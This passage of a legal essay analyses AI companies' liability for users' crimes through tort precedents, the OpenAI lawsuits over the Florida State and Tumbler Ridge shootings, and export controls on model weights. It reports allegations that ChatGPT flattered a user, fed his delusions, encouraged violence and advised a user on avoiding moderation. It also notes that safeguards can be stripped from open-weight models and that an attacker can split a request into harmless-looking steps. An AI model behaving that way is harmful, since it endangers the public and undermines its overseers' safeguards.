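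Mexico relied on the third exception when it sued seven American gun makers in 2021. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes that Mexico wanted billions of dollars for violence by drug cartels. It alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew to be selling guns illegally to traffickers, and that they put no controls on their distributors. It also objected to military-style rifles, to guns with Spanish names that the cartels liked, and to serial numbers that criminals could remove. Mexico argued that all this amounted to aiding and abetting the dealers' illegal sales.

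The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim against Smith & Wesson in June 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, reprints most of Justice Elena Kagan's reasoning. Kagan wrote that an accomplice must take part in a crime and want to bring it about. Failing to prevent a crime is seldom enough, and an ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice by knowing that some customers will misuse his goods.

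Kagan compared two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, even after federal officials warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

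In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an Islamic State attack on a nightclub sued several social media companies. They alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms but failed to find and remove its accounts. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the companies had treated the group like their billion-plus other users and given it no special help. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Allegations That Social Media Companies Did Not Do Enough* explains that offering a service to the public does not by itself make the provider an accomplice, even if the provider learns that some people use the service illegally. The more remote the service is from the crime, the stronger the evidence of deliberate help must be. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was narrow, according to Akerman's *Social Media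 Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS*.

Kagan found the gun makers' position much closer to Twitter's than to the pharmacy's. She had little doubt that illegal sales took place and the makers knew it, and she accepted that they could have done more to identify the dealers responsible. But Mexico had not named any of those dealers or pointed to a specific illegal sale. The makers sold to independent distributors, who supplied honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms. The rifles and the Spanish names also appealed to lawful buyers, and federal law did not require tamper-proof serial numbers.

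As with file-sharing software, this reasoning discourages suppliers from learning how their products are misused, because a manufacturer that never studies where crime guns come from faces less legal risk than one that does and then acts on only some of what it finds.

The justices did not consider whether the gun makers had been careless, because the 2005 act blocks ordinary negligence claims. Justice Jackson wrote separately that Congress had wanted legislatures, not courts, to decide which duties to impose on the industry. Congress has given AI companies no comparable protection, so people harmed by their products can sue for negligence, which Mexico could not do, although a court may still rule that the companies owed them no duty.

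### A mushroom guide and a murder manual

Some of the closest precedents for a chatbot's answers involve books. In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book contained misleading information about the deadliest species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text.

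In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher. It held that the paper and print of a book may be a product, but the ideas and expression in it are not. Judge Joseph Sneed worried that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from writing about anything that might lead to an injury, even cutting trees or keeping bees. He also rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, and the First Amendment's protection of speech weighed against creating one.

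The plaintiffs' best comparison was with aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. Sneed replied that the charts were highly technical tools, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book about how to use one. He added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product. He also noted that a publisher can take on a duty voluntarily. The publisher of *Good Housekeeping* had once been liable for a defective product because it had examined it and given it the magazine's seal.

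The second book was a murder manual published by Paladin Enterprises. In 1993 James Perry followed its instructions when he killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and the boy's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin conceded that it had assisted Perry and had intended criminals to use the book, and its only defence was freedom of speech. The trial judge ruled in its favour.

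In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects people who argue in the abstract that lawbreaking is justified, but not people who deliberately teach criminals how to break the law. Courts had already upheld convictions for teaching tax evasion at public meetings, and one had held that mailing drug-making instructions to strangers could support a conviction for aiding and abetting. The judges reasoned that if a wide audience were a complete defence, somebody could publish plans for poisoning a city's water supply, with the admitted aim of helping a poisoner, without liability. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, according to Cederqvist's *US court finds publisher liable for aiding and abetting murder* (1998).

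The ruling poses a limited threat to other publishers, because the judges accepted that freedom of speech may sometimes prevent liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that a reader could misuse information. Otherwise, anyone who published useful facts to a large audience would risk a lawsuit. The judges did not have to decide how far that protection goes, because Paladin had conceded its intent. They thought a jury could have found the same intent without the concession, partly from the nature of the book and its marketing. Paladin settled before a jury could consider the question.

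### Where a chatbot fits

The supplier of a non-defective product is usually liable for a customer's crime only if the supplier intended the crime or knew something specific about the customer. Paladin admitted intent. The pharmacy knew about its doctor, and Owen knew that Duncan was drunk. The gun makers and Twitter knew only that some people would abuse what they supplied, which was not enough. *Stevens* is an exception because anthrax is so dangerous that carelessness in guarding it could be enough for liability.

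A chatbot resembles a gun in that its maker offers it to the public on equal terms, most customers use it lawfully, and somebody else commits the crime. AI companies can therefore ask for a no-duty ruling like those that long protected gun sellers. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges may often need to limit developers' duties so that useful abilities stay available, but he considers complete immunity indefensible. The comparison fails when the company hosts the model itself, because it then receives the user's request directly and supplies the answer. Gun makers, as Kagan stressed, were two levels removed from the dealers.

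A chatbot supplies information, as the mushroom guide did, so its maker can argue that *Winter* and the First Amendment protect its answers. But unlike Putnam, which sold someone else's text, an AI company produces the answer with its own system. Ramakrishnan imagines a model wrongly identifying a poisonous mushroom as edible. The model may have generated the error itself or copied it from a database that the developer attached. He allows that the First Amendment might protect the developer, but he sees no good reason for the result to depend on the error's source.

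In one respect, a chatbot is more like a navigation chart than a gun. A California court described a chart as potentially lethal if, "contrary to its own design standards", it omitted the highest ground near a landing site. AI companies commonly train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, so a chatbot that gives a poisoner that help has failed by its maker's own standard, unlike a gun that fires for a murderer. The victim can then argue that the chatbot malfunctioned, without having to show that a working chatbot is too dangerous to sell.

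Ramakrishnan goes further and proposes that when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the case should go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Judging a model by the public's legitimate expectations, rather than by the maker's own standard, also prevents a company from protecting itself by promising less.

The Fourth Circuit judges found the manual's instructions so thorough that "it is as if the instructor were literally present". A chatbot can come closer to that than any book, since it can answer follow-up questions and correct a user's mistakes. But AI companies usually lack Paladin's intent. A company that forbids criminal use and tries to prevent it is hard to portray as wanting its customers to kill. A seller that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and advertises the result to criminals would be in much the same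 position as Paladin.

A hosted chatbot also differs from all three products in that its user may reveal a plan before carrying it out. Putnam and Paladin could not see their readers' plans, and a gun maker cannot see a buyer's. If a user names a target and asks for help, the company may have the specific knowledge that Mexico could not show gun makers had. It is less clear whether a company knows what is in a conversation that only its software has processed. The lawsuits against OpenAI over two mass shootings may help settle this.

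The design tests are poorly suited to lapses by human reviewers, which are not part of a chatbot's design. They are awkward even when the monitoring is automated. Ramakrishnan considers a separate AI model that monitors all of a company's chatbots and misses a planned cyberattack. Product liability could depend on whether that model counted as part of the product the company sold, which has little to do with how careful the company was. In a negligence case, the jury could simply consider whether the company took reasonable care to detect the plan.

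A cautious attacker would hide his plan, perhaps by posing as a student and asking for help with one technical step at a time. The company would then know only that some people misuse its tool, and that kind of general knowledge did not make the gun makers or Twitter liable. His victims would have to persuade a judge that the company owed them a duty of care, and show that it was careless in making a dangerous ability available to anyone who asked.

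## Lawsuits against OpenAI over two mass shootings

OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over two mass shootings, at Florida State University in April 2025 and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The plaintiffs say each attacker discussed violence with ChatGPT beforehand. No court has decided whether the company is liable for either shooting. The closest ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide.

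### A chatbot app as a product

Sewell Setzer III killed himself in February 2024 after using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, which had invested heavily in the company. Futurism reports that she alleged the chatbots had abused her son sexually and emotionally and that he had become obsessed with them. Her claims included negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

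The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on free-speech grounds. According to Courthouse News, Character Technologies cited earlier suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, rejected the free-speech defence, as the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. She let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

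Conway held that the app was a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself, not its ideas or expression. The Ninth Circuit had similarly distinguished a book from its ideas in the mushroom case. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A character's advice to a user is harder to classify, because it is expression but the app's design produced it.

She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Mealey's *Judge* (2025), a legal news report, slightly overstates this by describing it as a ruling that the outputs are not protected. According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*, a Georgia state judge had seemed to lean the other way in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided earlier that year.

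Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she made no finding about what caused the boy's death. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges. The free-speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that a higher court should take up the speech question quickly. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, and wounded several other people on the university's campus in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, and intend to seek the death penalty. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that he has pleaded not guilty. No jury has yet decided whether he is guilty, but the people suing OpenAI treat his guilt as a fact.

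Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026 (*Complaint*, 2026). Elizabeth Mall, a survivor, sued in July, and her complaint also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). Another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). Joshi and Mall quote several of ChatGPT's answers, and Joshi says that Florida police obtained the chat logs.

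In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over whether ChatGPT had advised the gunman. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. Mall cites the remark as a reason to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. This is a poor reason because a prosecutor's comment is not evidence. A charge against the company would normally require proof of what its employees knew or intended.

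Uthmeier's office filed a separate civil suit in June (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent that suit, which is based on consumer-protection law, back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

OpenAI has asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the victims' suits. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

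### Answers drawn from public facts

Some of the allegations are about ChatGPT's output. Joshi alleges that it identified guns in Ikner's photographs, explained how to handle them, and answered questions about the campus and media coverage of school shootings. On the day of the attack, she says, it described how the country would react to a shooting at the university and what the courts would do to the gunman. She also alleges that it fed his delusions and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change.

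An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions with information that could be found broadly" in public sources, and that it did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. The company's lawyers similarly argue in court that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

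This is a good defence to most of what the plaintiffs quote. None of the answers that Joshi quotes at length urges violence. A student can find out for himself when a campus building is crowded, and gun makers publish manuals, so ChatGPT's answers seem to have added little. Mall alleges that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, which is hard to believe because, by Joshi's account, he already had his stepmother's guns. Both women also say that ChatGPT explained a gun to him shortly before the attack, and that this gun failed to fire.

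OpenAI would need a different defence against the allegation of encouragement. If the logs show ChatGPT approving of violence to a man who was considering it, the company can't defend that as a fact from a public source and would have to rely on free speech. Joshi has already argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The murder manual's publisher lost its free-speech defence after conceding that it meant to help criminals, but neither woman claims that OpenAI wanted the shootings to happen.

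Both plaintiffs also expect OpenAI to invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability as publishers of material supplied by others. They argue that ChatGPT composes its own answers, which seems right even when the underlying facts come from elsewhere.

As with the coding tutor, an output-level standard strict enough to block these answers would also block them for honest users, such as hunters, journalists and students writing about gun violence. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument when they rely on everything else Ikner had told ChatGPT.

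### A plan spread over months of conversation

According to Joshi, Ikner told ChatGPT over several months that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied. He asked about suicide and whether the local news would report it. He discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings, uploaded pictures of guns, and finally asked about a shooting at his own university. She argues that all this would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an attack. She alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversations nor sent them to a human reviewer.

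OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The complaints make the pattern look more obvious than it would have been at the time. Joshi's lawyers chose the alarming exchanges from hundreds of chats, some of which were about homework, exercise and hairstyles. Many lonely students must ask a chatbot about depression or about a shooting in the news, and hardly any of them become killers. But very few users can have uploaded photographs of guns, discussed several school shootings and asked what would follow a shooting on their own campus. A jury would need to know how many other users did all three, and OpenAI is probably the only party that can find out.

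These claims depend heavily on whether OpenAI "knew" what was in the conversations. Mall accuses the company of aiding and abetting the shooting, and alleges that it had actual knowledge of the plan because the chat logs contained it. But she and Joshi also complain that no human reviewed the conversations in time. If no employee read them, OpenAI knew of the plan only if the law counts text its software processed as the company's knowledge. Even then, the Supreme Court's decisions on gun makers and Twitter suggest that Mall would have to show that OpenAI wanted the crime to succeed, or at least helped deliberately. Those decisions interpret federal law, though, and her claim is under Florida law.

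Both plaintiffs also claim negligent entrustment, the wrong a car owner commits by handing the keys to a drunk friend. This claim can succeed if OpenAI should have known Ikner was dangerous, even if it didn't know. OpenAI's position is in one way worse than the car owner's, because it could have closed the account at any time, while the owner can't stop the car once it has left.

### Flattery, memory and testing

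The plaintiffs' design claims concern choices that OpenAI made for all its users. One is how much ChatGPT flatters and agrees with people, which researchers call sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers higher, so the training can make a model more sycophantic. Mall argues that OpenAI's engineers can increase or reduce this tendency.

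She cites an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI withdrew the update after admitting that it had made the model too flattering. But OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting, so it cannot have affected anything ChatGPT told Ikner. The admission still supports her narrower point that the company can detect and reduce sycophancy.

The evidence about testing has a similar weakness. Joshi cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which said OpenAI had given it less time than before to examine two new models, o3 and o4-mini. But by her own account, OpenAI published its safety report on those models the day before the shooting, and Ikner's conversations had begun months earlier. Mall goes back to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and, days later, the senior safety researcher Jan Leike resigned, saying that safety had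 "taken a backseat to shiny products". That evidence may influence a jury considering punitive damages, but it doesn't identify a test that would have revealed the failure in this case.

ChatGPT's memory gives the plaintiffs a stronger argument. Since 2024, ChatGPT has by default stored details from users' past conversations to make later answers more personal. Joshi alleges that it recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian. OpenAI therefore already had a way to connect conversations, and the plaintiffs complain that it used this to make ChatGPT friendlier but not to piece together warning signs. That makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that a safer design was technically impossible. It can still argue that such a design would have raised too many false alarms, or that people who let a chatbot remember their tastes have not agreed to let it assess whether they are dangerous.

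The plaintiffs also say OpenAI's system for sending dangerous conversations to human reviewers was inadequate. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". This is an admission about the product's design, but OpenAI made it after the shooting and gave the example of a suicidal user.

Mall lists sixteen safeguards that she says were available, including filters, detection of risk across conversations, human review and delayed releases. A list this long is less persuasive than one specific change that would have stopped Ikner. The two complaints also conflict over training on human feedback, which OpenAI already used. Joshi recommends it as a safeguard, while Mall blames it for sycophancy.

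OpenAI's main reply to the product claims is that ChatGPT is not a product. The ruling in *Garcia* weakens this argument, but another judge can disagree. Conway's distinction between an app's defects and its expression could also still exclude much of what the plaintiffs object to. Claims about memory and human review concern the app, while complaints about particular answers seem to concern expression more than the app. Sycophancy falls in between. Even if OpenAI wins this argument, the plaintiffs can still sue for ordinary negligence.

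The company also argues that it is not responsible for somebody else's crime. This defence covers all the claims, whether they concern output, use or design. It is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and Joshi says that OpenAI foresaw this kind of misuse. She may find it harder to show that a better-designed ChatGPT would have prevented the attack, since Ikner could have used a search engine if it had refused to answer. Her case on causation is stronger for the lack of human review than for anything ChatGPT told him, because a reviewer who read his conversations and called the police might have prevented the attack.

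### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at a school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

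In this case OpenAI cannot claim that it was unaware of the user, because it flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI admits the ban. She later opened a second account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that staff discussed whether to tell the police and the company decided not to. After the shooting, Altman wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He thereby confirmed that the company made no report, but he did not concede that the law required one.

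Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, where it is based, for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more suits followed around the start of September, after mediation failed. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from the talks, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province also sued OpenAI and Altman in October.

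OpenAI has asked for dismissal on two separate grounds. In dozens of motions filed in September, it argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Dismissal on this ground would not settle whether OpenAI did anything wrong, because the victims could sue again in Canada. They would probably recover less there, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. OpenAI also says in the motions that the case involves the local police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, which suggests it will argue that others had better chances to prevent the attack.

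The second ground is that OpenAI had no legal duty to alert the police. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, the full text of the motion became public on 7 December 2026, some weeks after OpenAI filed it. In the motion, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

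These figures are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT was an eager accomplice, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody, because a company has reason to look closely at a user whose requests its own product refuses 1,800 times. They also don't show what ChatGPT did in the other conversations. Bot Mutiny notes a report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation, and a few harmful answers may matter more than hundreds of refusals.

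The plaintiffs also allege that updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version. After several "safe completions" (answers that help only as far as the safety rules allow), she wrote that she would use another company's AI, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is accurate, it weakens the link between ChatGPT's answers and the attack. It has little bearing on OpenAI's decision, made months earlier, not to call the police.

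So far the judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has ruled on secrecy but apparently not on either ground for dismissal. On 3 December she refused to keep the quoted chats under seal. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as specific instructions for making weapons. The parties are still negotiating over the complete logs.

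### Whether a chatbot company must warn

American tort law does not generally require people to protect a stranger from another person's violence, even when a phone call would be enough to prevent it. The main exceptions depend on a special relationship, and the best known concerns psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient made a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

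OpenAI argues that it has no such "special duty to warn". There are sensible reasons to treat it differently from a therapist, who has professional training and meets each patient in person. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its employees never read most of their conversations. Many users write violent fiction or express anger that they will never act on. If the company reported all these users, the police would have too many reports to investigate, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot that had been urging them to seek help.

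This argument is much more convincing for the Florida shooting than for Tumbler Ridge. By June 2025 OpenAI's staff had singled out Van Rootselaar's account, read enough to ban it and discussed calling the police, which put them in a position quite like a therapist's. It is less clear that they had learned of a serious threat to anyone in particular. Descriptions of gun violence are not necessarily threats, and the attack came eight months later. The chat logs may show whether she had mentioned the school, her family or a plan.

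Some evidence suggests that a duty to report need not produce a large number of reports. Mall alleges that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI's staff considered about ten cases in which users had discussed extreme violence or mass shootings, and that senior leaders chose not to report most of them. Van Rootselaar's case was among the ten. Sending ten reports to the police seems a small burden if one of them might have saved eight lives. But the staff had presumably already discarded weaker cases, and a company that fears lawsuits would report many of those too.

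The plaintiffs may not need a special relationship. The general rule protects people who only fail to help, but someone whose own conduct makes the danger worse owes an ordinary duty of care, subject to the policy exceptions that have protected gun sellers. The plaintiffs therefore have good reason to stress what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, and OpenAI has good reason to present itself as a bystander that received her messages and mostly refused to help her.

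Even if the duty exists, the victims must prove that a report would have made a difference. The Canadian police would have had to take it seriously in mid-2025 and take action that still had an effect in February. This is uncertain, but a jury could infer causation as in *Zuchowicz*, because the purpose of reporting a potential killer is to prevent killings.

### Whether it is safer not to look

OpenAI would have a better defence over Tumbler Ridge if none of its staff had read Van Rootselaar's messages. The company flagged the account, its staff argued about it, and the record of that argument is now the best evidence against OpenAI. A rival that never monitored its users would have no such record. If a duty to warn begins only when a company actually knows of a danger, lawyers may advise companies to employ fewer reviewers and keep fewer notes. The file-sharing companies in *Grokster* had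 a similar reason to avoid learning what their users copied.

The law has a partial remedy in wilful blindness, which Mall pleads as an alternative to actual knowledge. Courts treat a defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it. But the Supreme Court set a strict test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe the fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who is told that a user seems to be planning a shooting, and orders staff not to open the file, would meet that test. A company that never set up any monitoring probably would not, because it would have no suspicion about any particular user.

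Mall also claims negligent undertaking, arguing that because OpenAI chose to monitor its users, it had to do so carefully. The *Good Housekeeping* case rested on similar reasoning. Used alone, though, this theory makes the problem worse, because it applies only to companies that monitor. It is also hard to see how patchy monitoring left Mall in more danger than no monitoring would have. Her argument would be stronger if she could show that somebody relied on OpenAI's promises, such as a university that saw no need for its own precautions.

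A better answer is to make the duty depend on what a careful company would have found out. Joshi takes this approach when she alleges that OpenAI "knew or should have known" that Ikner was dangerous. Under that rule, failing to look is itself careless, so a company gains nothing by not knowing. This is a design-level standard because the jury would be judging the company's decision whether to monitor. The jury would also have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. Requiring software to look for rare combinations of warning signs, and trained staff to read only the conversations it flags, is more plausible than requiring employees to read everybody's conversations.

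Even this doesn't work for open-weight models. If a rule required companies to monitor only the models they host, they would have another reason to publish their weights, unless the law also judged the decision to publish.

Legislators could also reward companies that look for threats. The California statute protects therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about a threat. If AI companies had the same protection, a reviewer who found a threat would help the company's defense in court. But companies might then report far too much, because a missed threat could cost them millions while a needless report would cost them nothing. Legislators could reduce that risk by protecting only reports that a trained reviewer had read and approved, which would also give companies a reason to hire more reviewers.

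## Export controls on AI model weights

The lawsuits over the two shootings began after people had died, but export control law applies earlier, when a company is about to send something abroad and may need the government's permission. Much of this law concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses, so officials have decades of experience with products that most buyers want for honest purposes and a few want for weapons.

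### Control lists and catch-all controls

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which dual-use exports need a licence. One method is a control list, which describes items by their technical properties. The list covers an advanced chip if its processing performance reaches a stated figure, whether the customer wants it for weather forecasts or missile design. This is a test of the item's design, although the customer's country can affect whether the exporter needs a licence.

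A catch-all control covers items that are not on any list. Even ordinary glassware needs a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons. Similar rules cover nuclear and biological weapons, missiles, and military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can also notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of sale needs a licence. A catch-all control is a use-level test because it depends on who the buyer is and what the buyer will do.

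Exporters cannot easily claim ignorance, because the American regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts. This is easier to prove than wilful blindness in the *Global-Tech* patent case, which required deliberate steps to avoid the truth.

### Category 4E091

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security put AI model weights on the export control list for the first time, in a new category called 4E091. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to send certain weights to any country. The rule covered closed-weight models, those whose weights the developer has not published, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computational operations.

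BIS focused on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Outsiders can often copy or work out a model's architecture, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards more easily.

BIS called training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, "a reasonable proxy" for the model's performance. Developers set a compute budget before training starts, so they would know in advance whether the rule applied. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling those weights would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make activities that threaten national security significantly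 easier.

Every licence application faced a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything a model can do. Because anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, the government would struggle to stop them from spreading. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Canada. If they adopted specified security measures, they could receive weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applied to foreign developers' models if they were trained on chips made with American technology.

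The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS knew of none trained above the compute threshold, and it judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It thought that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks. BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time somebody published a stronger open one.

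These exemptions were reasonable in January 2025, but they created an odd incentive. A developer needed a licence to sell its weights to a hospital in Brazil but could publish them openly without one. BIS promised to keep monitoring open-weight models, though it would have needed a new rule to control one that turned out to be dangerous.

The rule put no new limits on foreigners' use of hosted models. BIS wanted people abroad to benefit from the models while the weights stayed somewhere secure. This left developers' own safeguards as the main protection against a foreign user who asked a model for help with a weapon.

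### Eighteen months without enforcement

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It said it would formally rescind the rule and replace it.

A year later it had done neither, and the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. If so, the department should have submitted it to both houses of Congress before it took effect. Commerce replied that it had only started a process and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, rejected this argument and found that the promise not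 to enforce was a rule. GAO reasoned that the order to staff was definitive and applied to every exporter, and that the department had identified no further procedure that might change it.

On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule that controlled exports of AI model weights. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the category for weights, 4E091, among the parts removed. Neither that list nor BIS's own summary mentions a new control on weights. Closed weights remain subject to the catch-all controls, which apply even to items without a list entry.

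### Catch-all controls on training chips

On the day it announced the end of enforcement, BIS also published a policy statement about chips for training AI models. BIS warned that existing catch-all controls could require a licence to sell advanced chips if the exporter knew somebody would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement was mainly about training on behalf of companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It covered sales to cloud companies that rent out their chips, and Americans who help with such training.

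If export controls depend on what a model is for, the size of its training run does not matter. They cover a small model for designing nerve agents, while leaving out a huge one for translating films. This is much closer to what governments worry about than a rule based on size. But the exporter has to know what the model is for, and the buyer may not have decided. A company can train a general-purpose model this year and offer it to an intelligence agency next year.

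The November 2026 rule avoids this difficulty by basing the licence requirement on the customer instead of the purpose. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers.

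The rule depends on where a company is headquartered, because that is easier to establish than what the company intends. It therefore also applies to a Chinese hospital group training a model to read X-rays, although BIS will consider each license application on its merits. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, because it considers them less of a threat.

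### One sale under both tests

Suppose an American developer has a closed-weight, general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A drug company in Brazil wants to buy a copy of the weights and run the model on its own servers to keep its research confidential.

Under category 4E091, the developer would have needed a licence for the Brazilian sale and would probably not have got one, even if the buyer was honest. A Danish drug company with good security could have bought the same weights without a licence. Under a catch-all control, the Brazilian sale needs no licence as long as drug research is the only use the developer knows of.

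If the drug company is secretly a front for a foreign chemical weapons programme, the list test still blocks the sale without anybody having to find out. The catch-all control depends on what the developer has noticed. The developer probably knows enough to need a licence if the buyer has no laboratory and asks for a version that will discuss nerve agents, but the sale goes ahead if the buyer has a convincing website and asks for nothing unusual.

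If the model had been trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, the list test would not have applied, even if the model was equally useful to a weapons programme. The catch-all control would apply as before. If the developer published the weights, the front company could download them without triggering either test.

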